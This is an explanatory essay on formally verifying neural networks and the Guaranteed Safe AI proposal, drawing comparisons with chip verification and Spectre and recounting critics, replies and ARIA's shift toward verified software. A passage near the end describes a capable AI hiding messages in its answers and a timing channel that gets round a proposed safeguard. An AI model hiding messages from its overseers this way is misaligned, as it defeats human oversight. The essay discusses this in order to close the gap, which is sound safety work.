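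A steering network that always drives straight ahead would satisfy all of these requirements. Its steering angle is always 0, so the angle doesn't change when the input changes slightly, never falls when an input rises, and doesn't depend on any part of the input. Mirrored photographs also get opposite angles, because the opposite of 0 is 0. Intel's leak check has the same weakness, since an operation that always wrote zeros would pass. But Intel also had a full specification for most operations. For networks, engineers have to combine such requirements with tests of accuracy.

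### From what people mean to what a tool accepts

People usually care about a whole system, while a verifier accepts only statements about lists of numbers. Cordeiro and colleagues divide the proof into three steps to connect the two. For a car, the steps might be:

1. For certain lists of pixel values, the network gives "pedestrian" the highest score.
2. Therefore, the detector recognises pedestrians in camera images.
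3. Therefore, the car stops for pedestrians.

Verifiers deal with step 1, but step 2 is very hard to justify because nobody has mathematically defined the images a car's camera will produce. The most common substitute is a small region around each training image, but a photograph of an unfamiliar street will normally lie outside all these regions.

Even a yes-or-no input complicates verification. Developers may represent "yes" as 0 and "no" as 1. An exact specification would allow only those two values, but each yes-or-no input adds cases to the proof, and ten such inputs have 1,024 possible combinations. Engineers therefore usually allow every number from 0 to 1. The verifier may then report a counterexample in which the input is 0.97, which represents neither "yes" nor "no".

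The languages these tools use are another weak point. Cordeiro and colleagues found that the one-line definition of robustness took a couple of thousand lines to write in the standard format for verification problems, even for small images of digits. The format also couldn't express requirements about neurons inside the network. The common file format for networks has no complete mathematical definition. Its documentation describes convolution, a basic operation in image networks, in one sentence, as taking an input and a filter and computing an output. By contrast, chip engineers who check an adder have an IEEE standard that specifies how to round the result.

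Researchers have built better specification languages, including CAISAR and Vehicle, which can refer directly to a set of training images. These languages make it easier to write down requirements, but people still have to work out what the requirements should be.

### Proofs about the outside world

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes a family of methods for proving much more than robustness. Each method has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how an AI system's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier proves that, under the world model, the system meets the specification.

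If an AI system managed an electricity grid, the world model would describe how currents respond when a switch opens, and the specification might be that no cable may carry more than its limit. The verifier would have to prove that a plan obeys the limit before the system could carry it out. It could do this without examining the system's weights, much as an equivalence checker can approve a netlist without examining the synthesis program.

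Andrew Dickson argued in 2024 that the world is too complicated for a proof about a model to count as a proof about the world, and he expected models of the most serious dangers to remain very rough. One of his examples was the computer that helped a NASA rover land on Mars. Engineers formally verified its design but proved nothing about the landing, which could have failed for many other reasons. He also pointed out that even a perfect model needs data about the starting conditions, and nobody could measure a human body in enough detail to predict what a new virus would do to it.

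Nora Ammann, one of Dalrymple's co-authors, replied to this and other criticisms. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (Ammann, 2025) argues that a world model has to be true but doesn't have to be exact. For example, if a model specifies only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees, a proof can use that bound without the exact temperature. Chip verification uses the same idea, called abstraction.

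For viruses, Ammann suggests asking only whether any of a virus's proteins could help it enter a human cell, which avoids simulating a whole body. The test would reject some harmless and even useful things, such as certain gene therapies, but Ammann accepts that. Even this is very ambitious. Zac Hatfield-Dodds said in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that biological proofs would need about a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

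It is hard to know whether the model allows for everything that could happen. Engineers can prove that an abstraction includes every behaviour of the RTL because they have the RTL, but nobody has a complete description of a cell to compare a model with. A model that omits an important effect looks cautious but is wrong, like a specification that omits timing.

Ammann's answer is partly to monitor the system while it runs. If measurements differ from what the model predicts, a simpler and more cautious controller takes over. A comment under the reply, apparently by Hatfield-Dodds, calls monitoring an excellent idea but "entirely pointless" for anyone who believes they have a guarantee. Intel's experience suggests that checks are useful even when there is a proof. Its engineers had a proof about the Core i7's execution cluster, and checkers still exposed many wrong assumptions behind it. Intel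 could run these checkers in simulation before it manufactured anything, but a monitor on a power grid may detect a wrong assumption only after something has started to go wrong.

### How much the defenders promise

Dickson also thought that advocates were promising a failure rate of zero. Martinez Suñe replied in a comment that this misrepresents the proposal, because the specification can set a limit on the probability of harm. Ammann's example is a proof that a component has at most a 1% chance of exceeding 15°C. Such a proof still depends on the accuracy of the model's probabilities.

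Ammann also limits the method to areas that scientists understand well, such as electricity grids and supply chains. He doesn't consider it promising for chatbots, because natural language is too open for anyone to specify safety formally. The two sides therefore agree about one of the most common uses of AI. The commenter, reportedly Hatfield-Dodds, objects that advocates describe narrow, well-understood areas when arguing that the method is feasible, but general AI systems when arguing that it is important. The commenter calls the proposal "vaporware" and asks for a demonstration. Another commenter considered that unfair, since the proposal was less than a year old and its authors had not promised any significant projects by then.

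One of Ammann's proposals has a gap much like the one behind Spectre. A very capable AI system might hide a message to people or other programs in its answers. To prevent this, Ammann would require the system to prove that its answer is the only correct one. It could then only give that answer or decline, which conveys at most one bit of information. But a commenter pointed out that it might also convey information by answering some questions faster than others. If it could choose among eight distinguishable delays, it would have 2 × 8 = 16 possible signals, or four bits. An engineer who knew about this gap could close it by releasing every answer after the same delay.

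### A chip designer's objection

In the discussion under Dickson's essay, Steve Kommrusch supported Dickson. Kommrusch spent more than 25 years designing chips at HP, National Semiconductor and AMD before moving into machine learning. In *All of Steve Kommrusch's Comments + Replies*, he says that chip companies often use formal verification on smaller parts of a design but still need random tests for the whole. One proof he cited, about a division circuit, took seven and a half hours to run.

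He also pointed out that chips are an easy case. Their designers can work with ones and zeros and ignore electrical noise, and they have a strong incentive to make designs easy to check. Even so, they can prove only parts of a chip correct, so he expected AI capabilities to advance faster than proof, and wanted better tests. He suggested, among other things, checking that tests switch every neuron in a model on and off. This is close to neuron coverage, which has been a poor guide to finding errors.

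Steve Omohundro, another co-author of the proposal, replied that the tools behind such proofs search through cases and don't use higher mathematics. A chip's designers presumably have reasons to believe the whole design works, and he expected AI systems to turn those reasons into formal proofs. He agreed that tests are useful when faults appear at random, but an attacker looks for the rare input that nobody tested, and only a proof can rule out every such input. He argued that nobody should expose the public to a system without provable limits on its safety.

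Omohundro is right about tests, but Spectre shows that attackers also look for what a specification leaves out. Another commenter made a similar point about bridges. The usual design rules work because the engineers who follow them want the bridge to stand, and an engineer who wanted a bridge to collapse could follow all the rules and still build one that did.

In a later comment under Ammann's reply, Omohundro said that a security proof needs a model of the attacker. He wrote that proofs about software are enough if attackers can use only the digital channels that designers intended, but that physical attacks require a model of the device. Spectre doesn't fit neatly into either kind of attack. The attacker only runs ordinary software, but a proof about software that relied on the processor's manual would miss the leak because the manual doesn't describe the relevant timing.

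He also described a much easier goal for the machines that make DNA. A committee would approve a list of safe sequences, and engineers would prove that the machine can't make anything else. That is a claim about software and hardware, close to what chip engineers already prove. The committee would still need biology to decide which sequences are safe, but nobody would have to express that biology as a formula.

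### A turn towards software

Dalrymple directed a programme on these ideas, Safeguarded AI, at ARIA, a British public research funding agency. In November 2025, ARIA (2025) announced that it would stop investing in specialised AI systems that use the programme's mathematical tools and would expand the tools instead. Dalrymple explained that every leading AI model of the previous year had been more capable than he had expected.

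ARIA's *Safeguarded AI programme thesis v2* now describes a toolkit that large numbers of AI agents could use to produce formally verified designs and software. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the programme will apply the toolkit to cybersecurity, and Dalrymple is now its technical adviser.

ARIA attributes the change to the speed of AI progress, not to the criticism. But the new focus is an area where the critics already accepted that proofs work. Dickson wanted researchers to keep developing tools that verify code, and Hatfield-Dodds said in his talk that he broadly favoured using AI to write verified software, though he didn't consider it a substitute for work on AI safety.

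Proofs that took less effort would have helped Intel with the work its engineers had not finished when the Core i7 went to manufacture, but they would not have prevented Spectre. If AI agents write a design, its specification and the proof that connects them, a checker can reject a faulty proof, but someone still has to notice that the specification omits timing.
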